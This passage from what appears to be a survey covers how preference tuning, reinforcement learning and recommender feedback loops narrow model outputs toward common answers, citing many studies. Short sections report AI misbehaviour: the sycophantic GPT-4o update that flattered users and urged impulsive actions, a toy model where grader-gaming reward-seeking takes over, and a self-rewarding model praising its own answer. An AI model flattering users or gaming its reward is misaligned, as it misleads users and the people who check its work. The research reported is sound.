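After training on chat, the implicit reward did ten points better on mathematics and code, and the researchers did not establish why. It does worse when familiar content is reworded, which could matter for rare answers because they have few examples in the data. Suppose graders prefer a question about what is disturbing someone's sleep to a list of tips. An explicit reward model is more likely to reward the same question in another wording. Reinforcement learning can then reinforce that question whenever the model generates it, whereas DPO may mainly affect the wordings in its data.

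Razin and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to recognise good answers without becoming able to produce them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward. But the tuned model never generated a correct route.

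The formula for the implicit reward shows how both can be true. At β = 0.1, a response gets a one-point lead if it becomes about 22,000 times likelier while its rivals' probabilities stay the same. A correct route that started at one in a trillion would then be at about one in 45 million, so users would almost never see it even though the model has learned which routes are good.

### Variety lost before preference tuning

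A model may also lose the alternatives to its usual answer before preference tuning begins. According to figures from Karouzos and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning accounts for more than half of the variety that the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 lost during training.

The final Think and Instruct models wrote less varied stories than the base model, although their vocabulary was more varied. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for each of the final models. An AI judge still preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all the variety in stories but tied with the base model on quality, which is unsurprising because nothing in their training rewarded good writing.

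On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's first answer was right 56 per cent of the time, and Think's was right 93 per cent of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, every version solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems. The base model could already produce a right answer to almost every problem, and training made it much more likely to do so on the first attempt.

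However, the most frequent answer can be wrong. On questions built around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered every model's accuracy, because the models gave the misconception most often.

### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

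A model with a 1 per cent chance of giving a right answer on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of giving at least one in 256 attempts. If training cut the chance per attempt to 0.01 per cent, the chance over 256 attempts would drop to 2.5 per cent, but the average score on single attempts would barely change. Pass@1 therefore measures how often a model gives right answers, while pass@256 is sensitive to right answers that it gives only rarely.

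Most research using pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program typically gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLVR is a useful comparison with preference tuning because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on a grader who might prefer familiar text. Any advantage that frequent answers gain must therefore come from the training itself or from the model's starting point.

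In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

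With that many attempts, a model might get the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in less than 5 per cent of its attempts, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The base model also assigned reasonable likelihoods to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and gives it no new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

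### Is concentrating on known answers a kind of learning?

If a base model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100 and the trained model solves it in 80, Yue and colleagues would say that training added no new ability, because the base model could already solve the problem. But training did not reinforce what was frequent, since 99 per cent of the base model's attempts failed. The model learned to pick out the right answer from many possible ones, which counts as learning about quality.

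If tuning helped when the right answer was already the most common one but hurt when a particular mistake was more common, that would support the view that it reinforces frequent answers. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 per cent on each of two problems. On the first, the remaining 60 per cent is spread over many mistakes, while on the second it all falls on one mistake. Making likely answers likelier, as a low temperature does, would raise the probability of the right answer on the first problem and lower it on the second. A model can improve a lot this way without any information about correctness, provided that its most common answers are usually right.

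Some of RLVR's gains seem to be of this kind. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites studies that got much of the same improvement by using sampling methods that favour likely answers, training models to be more certain, or even giving spurious rewards. A higher pass@1 alone therefore can't show how much a model learned from the rewards.

If a trained model solves a problem that its starting model failed in 256 attempts, training has probably made a very rare answer likely enough to be useful. The starting model might still have found the answer with more attempts, because it gives some probability to every text. But for someone who can make only 256 attempts, the difference between a very rare answer and an impossible one hardly matters.

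### Why rare correct answers get lost

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a trained model should do better than the original on every problem. All correct answers earn the same reward, so the odds of a correct answer are the original odds times $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, this turns a 1 per cent chance of success into 99.6 per cent, and a 0.01 per cent chance into 69 per cent. Pass@k should therefore rise for every k. If it falls, the cause is the training process rather than the objective.

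One cause is that sampling often misses rare correct answers. GRPO, the usual algorithm, draws a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them are wrong, they score the same and none is reinforced. With groups of eight, a correct answer that has a 1 per cent chance per attempt will be missing from 92 per cent of groups. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) found that losses at large k were concentrated on problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Keeping the model close to the base model on these problems, while training normally on the others, improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts.

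Common correct answers may also gain at the expense of rare ones. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that GRPO preferentially reinforces solutions that are already probable. In a small artificial task, GRPO's pass@32 at the hardest setting fell almost to chance. Adding a bonus for correct answers to which the model assigned low probability made the gains more even and raised pass@32 considerably. *CoRPO* (2025) describes related work in which penalising only wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, whereas reinforcing only correct ones reduced variety.

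The formula for the optimum also assumes that training can adjust each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters, and often the same strategies, for many problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows in a simplified model that once different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. Similarly, a student who learns to always start with algebra may do better on an exam overall but worse on the few questions that need a diagram.

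A different penalty can reduce such losses. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) used penalties computed on the original model's answers, so that training keeps returning to solutions the model might otherwise lose. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries.

### Longer training and larger tests

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover new reasoning strategies. But in a later post about a successor method, NVIDIA wrote that performance had stagnated or even begun to degrade after thousands of steps.

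Both sides of this dispute had relied on pass@k curves. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings in such curves were larger than chance would produce. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with the usual limits on answer length. Only one narrowly passed, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. The losses may still be real, because Yang calculated that for the ProRL model, such a test had only about a one in five chance of detecting a loss of the expected size.

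Length limits also distort the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 31 per cent of its attempts, and a version trained with reinforcement learning did so in 12 per cent. Unfinished attempts count as wrong, so part of the trained model's lead came from writing shorter answers. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one model's training data. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's success rate and that of its starting model.

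| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two small models had statistically clear losses, and neither of the larger ones did. So the ProRL model did lose some coverage, though its first attempts became much better. With only four models, it's hard to know whether size or some difference in training explains the contrast.

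Results on individual problems are more revealing than the averages. The starting model solved two problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, hard problems became easier. Among problems that a starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, those that improved were typically solved two to seven times as often after training.

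The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of previously solved problems on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. Yang gave the trained model the opening of a correct solution to these problems, up to 4,096 tokens long, but in most cases it still went wrong. On these problems, a frequent answer did displace a better one, even though the reward never favoured mistakes. But many correct answers that were just as rare at the start became much more common.

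Yang also trained models from a single starting point and gave each up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model given only supervised fine-tuning was ahead throughout, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from another model's answers can extend what a model is able to solve.

On some tasks, reinforcement learning extends what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that translates descriptions of programs into formal specifications. Within 256 attempts at each problem, the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 96.3 per cent of about 300 problems, while the fine-tuned model it started from solved 85.7 per cent. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model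 solved. It also solved more problems within eight attempts than the starting model did within 256.

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. On competition mathematics, open base models can often find a solution given enough attempts, so training can add few new ones and can lose some. *AuXSpec*'s starting model had more left to learn, and the paper cites earlier reports that prolonged training helps most where the starting model is weak. In both settings, training on correctness made many rare correct answers common. How well this carries over to preference tuning depends on the reward model, which, unlike a program that checks arithmetic, can wrongly give a rare good answer a low score.

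In 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Models could not have learned these proofs as common text. But the proofs don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the systems also depend on pretraining, reinforcement learning with checkable answers and how long they can reason. A proof checker can also pick out one correct attempt among thousands of failures, so a system can succeed even if it very rarely produces a correct proof. To measure what preference tuning contributed, researchers would have to compare how often the model finds a proof before and after that stage, with the same tools and number of attempts.

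## Feedback loops: when outputs become the next training data

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape its next training data. Reinforcement learning creates one by training a model on its own attempts, so the answers it already gives affect what it learns next. Recommender systems have one too, because they learn from clicks on the items they showed.

A feedback loop can preserve, increase or reduce an advantage. In the example of the two equally good films, the site showed one 9,000 times and the other 1,000 times, and one viewer in ten clicked on each. If the site divides its next 10,000 showings in proportion to clicks, the ratio stays at 9 to 1 however long the loop runs. If the leader also gets the best place on the page, so that showings are proportional to the square of the clicks, the ratio rises to 81 to 1 after one round and 6,561 to 1 after two. If the site holds the leader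 back, so that showings are proportional to the square root of the clicks, the ratio falls to 3 to 1 and then 1.7 to 1.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give the condition for a quantity μ that follows a simple rule from one round to the next:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

If $k$ is between −2 and 0, μ converges to $-b/k$ from any starting point. If $k$ is positive, the distance between μ and that point grows exponentially. With $b = 0$ and a starting value of 1, μ after 20 rounds is 0.12 when $k$ is −0.1 and 6.7 when $k$ is 0.1. In the film example, μ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two films' showings, and $k$ is 0 when showings are proportional to clicks, 1 when they are proportional to the square of clicks, and −0.5 when they are proportional to the square root.

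### Simulated recommenders

Few researchers can experiment on a live site, so most evidence about recommender loops comes from simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one, based on a rough idea of its value and its place in the recommender's list. The study compared four common types of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that was given every user's tastes. In one version, the recommenders trained on 50 steps of data and then ran for 50 more without retraining. In the other, they first trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the next 90.

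The researchers paired each user with the user the recommender considered most similar, and compared how much their choices overlapped with how much they would have overlapped under ideal recommendations. When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and it kept rising even though users got no more value from their choices. Users who got less value also generally made choices more like those of the user they were paired with. Users' tastes were fixed, so the growing similarity can't have come from people starting to like the same things.

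In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. Over 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the new ratings joined the training data. With all three recommenders, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue. The recorded tastes of women, who made up 28 per cent of the users, shifted further from their starting point than men's did. Chen and colleagues cite other simulations in which popular items became more popular.

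Mansoury and colleagues explain the trend with a formula. If the data hold $D$ ratings, the recommended films are more popular than the average in the data by θ, and users add $K$ new ratings, then average popularity in the data rises by

$$\frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

If each user adds one film per round, the rise is only 0.6 per cent of θ, so a large stock of old data slows the loop considerably. The formula also relies on the recommended films always being more popular than average. Users in the simulation chose films only by their position in the list, so they couldn't turn down a popular film on the grounds that it didn't appeal to them. Such refusals are one of the main things that might make the loop settle.

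Jiang and colleagues simulated a user whose interest in an item shifted slightly each time the user clicked on it or ignored it. There were 100 items, and the recommender showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed to five items, while the fifth, which chose at random, did not. Recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than ones that had to learn them from clicks. A steady supply of new items, combined with deliberate exploration, could stop the drift. But under the simulation's rule for changing tastes, interest in any item shown often enough was certain to become extreme, even with random recommendations. The simulation is therefore evidence about how recommenders affect the speed of the drift, but not evidence that real tastes drift to extremes.

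Language models' outputs feed back into training on several timescales. Within a reinforcement-learning run, a model learns from responses it has just generated. Between runs, developers tune new models on older models' outputs and on users' reactions to them. More slowly, people who read and write with language models produce the text and judgements that later models learn from.

### Within one training run

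At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, two equally good responses have the same ratio of probabilities as in the reference model, but that ratio can change during training. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu calculated how this happens when a model chooses directly among a few outcomes and training maximises only the average reward.

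Each outcome $i$ has an adjustable number $z_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Following the steepest route to a higher average reward changes $z_i$ at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is the outcome's reward and $\bar r$ is the current average. The factor $p_i$ is there because the model samples the outcome that often, and each sample contributes to the update. The ratio between two outcomes therefore changes according to

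$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) - p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

Suppose a model is asked to name a black cat. It answers "Shadow" 50 per cent of the time, "Inkwell" 30 per cent and random letters 20 per cent. Either name earns a reward of 1 and random letters earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Update signal | Signal under the proposed remedy |
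|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Inkwell | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Random letters | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

Shadow and Inkwell are equally good names, but Shadow has the larger update signal, which amplifies its lead over Inkwell in the strict sense of the term.

A common answer can even increase its lead over a better one for a while. Suppose an ordinary answer worth 0.9 points has a probability of 50 per cent, a better one worth 1 point has a probability of 10 per cent, and the remaining answers are worth nothing. The ordinary answer's signal is 0.175 and the better one's is 0.045. The ordinary answer loses this advantage only as the average reward approaches 0.9.

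### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues say that collapse onto a single outcome is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. That would be true if the difference between the two signals stayed the same or grew, but in this example it shrinks towards zero. Shadow and Inkwell gain only because they are better than average, and the average approaches 1 as the random letters disappear. The difference equals the letters' probability multiplied by Shadow's lead over Inkwell in probability, so it falls as the letters disappear.

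The following figures are not in the paper but follow from its equation. By the time the letters have fallen from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, Shadow's lead has grown from 1.7:1 to about 3.7:1. Reaching 0.1 per cent takes about nine times as long in total and brings the lead to about 9.5:1. The lead grows without limit, but ever more slowly, and a real training run would stop long before Inkwell disappeared. If every outcome had been equally good from the start, the ratio would not have changed.

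Real training differs from this idealised equation. GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group of answers by their spread, which makes the signal fade more slowly, although it still vanishes when every answer in the group is right. A group that by chance contains many Inkwells also gives Inkwell a larger push. The equation therefore shows a pressure towards common answers during training. A KL penalty can limit this pressure, although the paper describes collapse as independent of regularisation.

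One of the paper's experiments shows that the pressure can be strong. A small model moved through a grid to either of two destinations with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. It reached both early in training, but after training with GRPO it went to the one with more routes almost every time, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. An opinion that a language model can word in many ways might gain a similar advantage over one it can word in only a few.

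### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

The paper's remedy, called inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. This removes $p_i$ from the reward's part of the update, so the signal becomes $r_i - p_i R$, where $R$ is the sum of all the outcomes' rewards. In the last column of the table, Shadow's signal is now 0 and Inkwell's is 0.40, so Inkwell catches up until each name has probability one half.

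In practice, the method, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the current group of samples. It sets a minimum for the estimate so that rare outcomes don't receive enormous rewards. Sinha and colleagues tested it with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on puzzles that have several correct answers. The table shows the share of all correct answers that the tuned model found.

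| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal networks that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing block structures from a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules that fit the data | 10% | 61% |

In drug design, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct molecules with a score above 0.80, while a standard method found 5,695 with the same number of evaluations. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and the standard method found 418. But the gains depended on the settings. On the causal puzzles, with the minimum held constant, the model found 44 per cent of the answers with groups of 16 samples, 26 per cent with groups of 32 and 42 per cent with groups of 64.

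The drawback is that worse outcomes keep a share of the probability. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.5 end up with probabilities of two thirds and one third. Many poor outcomes can together be more likely than a good one. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have rewards of 0.05 each, the best outcome appears only one time in six.

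The method would be harder to apply to preference tuning than to puzzles. Adding one point to every reward makes no difference to a Bradley-Terry model, but it would change the method's split between outcomes worth 1 and 0.5 from 67–33 to 57–43, so the target would depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. The method also requires recognising when two responses are the same outcome. This is easy with logical rules, but 16 pieces of advice about sleep will normally all be worded differently. Each would then count as a separate outcome with a frequency of one in 16, and dividing by that frequency would multiply every reward by 16.

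Inverse probability scaling resembles the recommender technique of giving more weight to clicks on rarely shown items. That technique helps correct the estimate of how many people would click on a film if everyone saw it, a number that does not depend on what the site showed. In reinforcement learning, the model's samples already give a fair estimate of its average reward, so there is no such error to correct, and dividing by frequency changes the goal of training. Ordinary training maximises $\sum_i p_i r_i$, whereas the scaled updates are exactly those that would maximise $\sum_i r_i \log p_i$. Under the ordinary goal, losing Inkwell does not lower the total if Shadow takes its place. Under the new one, the penalty grows without limit as Inkwell's probability approaches zero. The new goal may suit someone who wants ten cat names, but probably not someone who wants the single best treatment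 for insomnia.

### Traits that spread across tasks

A trait such as flattery can appear in many different responses, so it can spread even if no single response becomes common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for separately measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. This could help distinguish a trait that earns reward from one that merely tends to appear in the same responses as something that does.

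A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely to emerge. A trick for passing one kind of programming test is reinforced only when that kind of test comes up, whereas working out what the grader will reward can help on every task. Each success makes the strategy more frequent, so later training reinforces it more often. In the model, sufficiently varied training made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. A trait that starts out rare may therefore become common if it is rewarded often enough.

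Chance can strongly influence the outcome when the grader changes along with the model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answer questions mostly about itself and then choose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all ended up somewhat different. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, while one praised its own answer as a well-structured draft that deserved full marks. As in the separate worlds of the Music Lab experiment, small early differences could grow because later judgements depended on them. Zhong describes this as a toy project. Half the runs used a different wording to ask for the reward, but runs with the same wording also differed from one another.

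### Retraining on chosen outputs

Midjourney, an image generator, produces four images for each request, and users can enlarge the one they like. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged images, which developers can then use to train new models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on outputs that users chose from its previous version.

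Suppose the cat-naming model generates pairs of answers, and users choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. Retraining on the chosen answers raises Shadow from 50 to 54.6 per cent and Inkwell from 30 to 32.8 per cent, while the random letters fall from 20 to 12.6 per cent. The ratio of Shadow to Inkwell is still 5 to 3. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, over many rounds, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, and that these keep their original proportions. If users choose from a very large number of options each time, $t$ rounds have the same effect as the KL-penalised objective with $β = 1/t$.

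However, the loop compounds any bias in the users' choices. If familiarity gives Shadow an undeserved lead of 0.1 points, each round with many options multiplies Shadow's advantage by about 1.1. After 50 rounds, that advantage has grown by a factor of about 150. A typicality bias too small to notice in one round could therefore remove almost all the alternatives.

The proof also assumes that each new model reproduces the chosen data exactly. In practice, developers keep a limited number of outputs. If they keep 1,000, a response expected to make up 0.1 per cent of them has a 37 per cent chance of being absent. A model retrained only on such data may never produce that response again.

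Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on small images of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever label it assigned. That reward did not single out any kind of object, but the proportions still became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some kinds of object than others.

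Adding real images in each round, so that they made up two thirds of the training data, kept the proportions roughly even while the average reward still rose. In theory, the drift is limited when curated outputs make up a small enough share of the data. For example, if users choose from four options and the chosen outputs are a fifth of the data, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds 1.4 nats. Real data protect less well against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not prevent malicious users from steering a model through their choices.

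### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained that its GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in a passage highlighted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also reports. OpenAI had earlier blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, in its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

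Thumbs ratings are more like clicks in a recommender system than ordinary preference labels. Users usually see one response instead of two, and only some rate it. The deployed model also determines which responses can be rated. If it often flatters people, the data will contain many ratings of flattering answers and almost none of the blunter ones it could have given.

The update is weaker evidence that flattery spread *because* it was already common. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination. The update was also only one turn of the loop. It does illustrate a reward that measured immediate approval and missed the later effects on users. Repeating the process with the same reward could have made the problem worse, but OpenAI stopped because of evidence that didn't come from that reward.

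### Through the public

Models from different companies can also become alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different language models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Preference tuning may contribute to this, but so may shared web text and fine-tuning one model on another's answers. The similarity alone doesn't show that a feedback loop caused it.

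Some evidence indicates that the narrowing reaches what people write. In a 2023 experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another than those written alone. This suggests that tuning mattered, though the experiment can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning. The added similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and participants' own sentences were no less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories as more creative when their writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but these stories were also more alike.

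The feedback loop is complete only if the model's outputs also change people's judgements. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift users' opinions on the topic they are writing about. It then models what could happen if people come to prefer what they are shown. In each round, users choose among the model's outputs, the model retrains on their choices, and the users' preferences move towards its average output. Without outside data, any kind of output can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' preferences. With enough outside data, the process reaches the same result wherever it starts.

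Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90 per cent of the images in every round were real, the proportions stayed nearly even in both cases.

We can learn little from these experiments about changing tastes, because the users' preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, their preferences were still mostly the original ones, so airplanes would probably have come to dominate even if tastes had been fixed. It is also unsurprising that the proportions stayed equal when nine tenths of the data were a balanced set of photographs. The formal guarantee requires a much smaller share of model output than the experiment used. With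 choices as sharp as the simulated users', it applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the training data comes from the model, though Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are worst cases.

The model also assumes that the outside data never change. That is reasonable for photographs of airplanes, but new human writing may already contain phrases and structures that people picked up from language models. The essay experiment is mildly reassuring because participants' own sentences had not become more alike, but it covered individual writing sessions rather than years of use. Text and judgements collected before chatbots became common would be free of their influence, but this older material cannot show what people want now.

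## Propensity correction: reweighting by the chance of being shown

Feedback loops do damage partly because recommenders are trained on their records as if every user had seen every item. If a site's operators know how likely each item was to be shown to each user, they can correct the records before training on them.

The standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each like or click by its propensity, the probability that the user would see the item. Suppose 900 of a site's 1,000 users see film A, and half of them like it. The other 100 see film B, and 80 per cent of them like it. The site records 450 likes for A and 80 for B. Dividing by the propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 500 for A and 800 for B, which estimate how many of the 1,000 users would like each film if everyone saw it.

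This works because if a user would like a film, the site records that like with probability $p$ and the correction counts it as $1/p$ likes. On average, that user contributes one like, however rarely the site shows the film.

In this example, the share of viewers who liked each film gives the same ranking without any weights. Weights are needed when some users are more likely than others to be shown a film. Suppose a site has 500 horror fans, 90 per cent of whom would like a particular horror film, and 500 other users, 20 per cent of whom would. It shows the film to 80 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others. The site records 360 likes from 400 fans and 10 likes from 50 others, so 82 per cent of viewers liked the film. Dividing each group's likes by its chance of being shown the film gives 360/0.8 + 10/0.1 = 550 likes, which is the true figure of 55 per cent of all 1,000 users.

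### What has to be true

The method requires propensities that are known or can be estimated. A site that chooses films by a lottery with recorded odds knows them. If users find films for themselves, researchers have to estimate the propensities from what they know about the users and the films. Errors in the propensities directly affect the result. If the site used 0.2 as B's propensity, it would estimate 400 likes for B and rank A first. In 2020, Chen and colleagues described checking such estimates as an open problem, and *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) still says that the method depends critically on their accuracy.

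Reweighting also requires that every item have some chance of being shown to every user who might like it. If the site never showed the horror film to users who weren't fans, the data would leave out the 100 of them who would have liked it, and reweighting couldn't correct for that.

The correction works only if exposure is unrelated to taste once the propensities account for the measured causes of exposure. Suppose the 100 people who saw film B did so because friends who knew their tastes had recommended it, and only 30 per cent of all users would like it. The site has no data on these recommendations, so it still divides the 80 likes by 0.1 and estimates that 800 users would like the film, when the true number is 300.

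Finally, the estimate must not be too noisy. If 800 users would like B and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of seeing it, the recorded likes vary around 80 with a standard deviation of about 8.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives a typical error of about 85 likes, compared with about 7 for film A. If the chance of seeing B were 1 per cent, the typical error would be about 280.

### Evidence from ratings and searches

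In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) first tested the method where they knew the right answer. They used a statistical model to fill in the missing ratings for 1,683 films by 944 MovieLens users and treated the completed ratings as the truth. They then revealed 5 per cent of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear, and used these to estimate the accuracy of several deliberately flawed predictors.

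| Predictor's mistake | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five stars to some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Gives five stars to as many four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate put the two predictors in the wrong order, because one-star ratings rarely appeared in the data and four-star ratings often did.

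Schnabel and colleagues also trained recommenders on real ratings. In a Yahoo music dataset, 15,400 users had rated songs they chose, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. On the random songs, a standard recommender had a mean squared error of 1.89, compared with 0.99 for the weighted version. However, the researchers used 5 per cent of the random ratings to estimate the propensities, so the weighted version had information that the standard one lacked. In a second test, 290 crowdworkers looked for a coat in a mock online shop, then rated coats they had explored and coats picked at random. The propensities came only from details of the workers and the coats, and weighting reduced the error less, from 1.20 to 1.09.

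Search engines have a similar problem. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, measured this effect on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with a result chosen at random from the first 21. If a result gets 100 clicks at the top and 25 when swapped into fifth place, users are about a quarter as likely to look at fifth place. The lowest propensity, or chance of being looked at, was about 0.12 times that of the top position.

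They then trained one ranking system on 21 days of clicks weighted by these propensities and another on the same clicks without weights. To compare two systems, they mixed the results of both into one list and recorded which system's results got more clicks. The weighted system beat the unweighted one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the site's hand-tuned system by 87 to 48, with 83 ties.

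In simulations, the unweighted system hardly improved with more clicks, while the weighted one approached the quality of a system trained on complete expert ratings. With few clicks, the unweighted system was better because noise degraded the weighted one. Overestimating the propensities of rarely seen results did little harm, but underestimating them could do significant harm.

### From films to responses

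The propensity of a language model's response is its likelihood under the model that generated it. Anyone with access to the model can calculate this exactly, whereas recommender researchers usually have to estimate propensities. Exposure is also unrelated to users' hidden tastes if the model's random sampling depends only on the prompt and nobody filters the responses afterwards.

The developers have to calculate each response's chance of being shown using the settings the model ran with. Temperature changes the probabilities, and settings that exclude unlikely tokens give some responses a probability of zero. The developers also need to know which model wrote each response, because comparison data sometimes come from a different model or a mixture of several, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*.

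To estimate how users would rate a new model π from ratings of an older model μ, one gives each rating the weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

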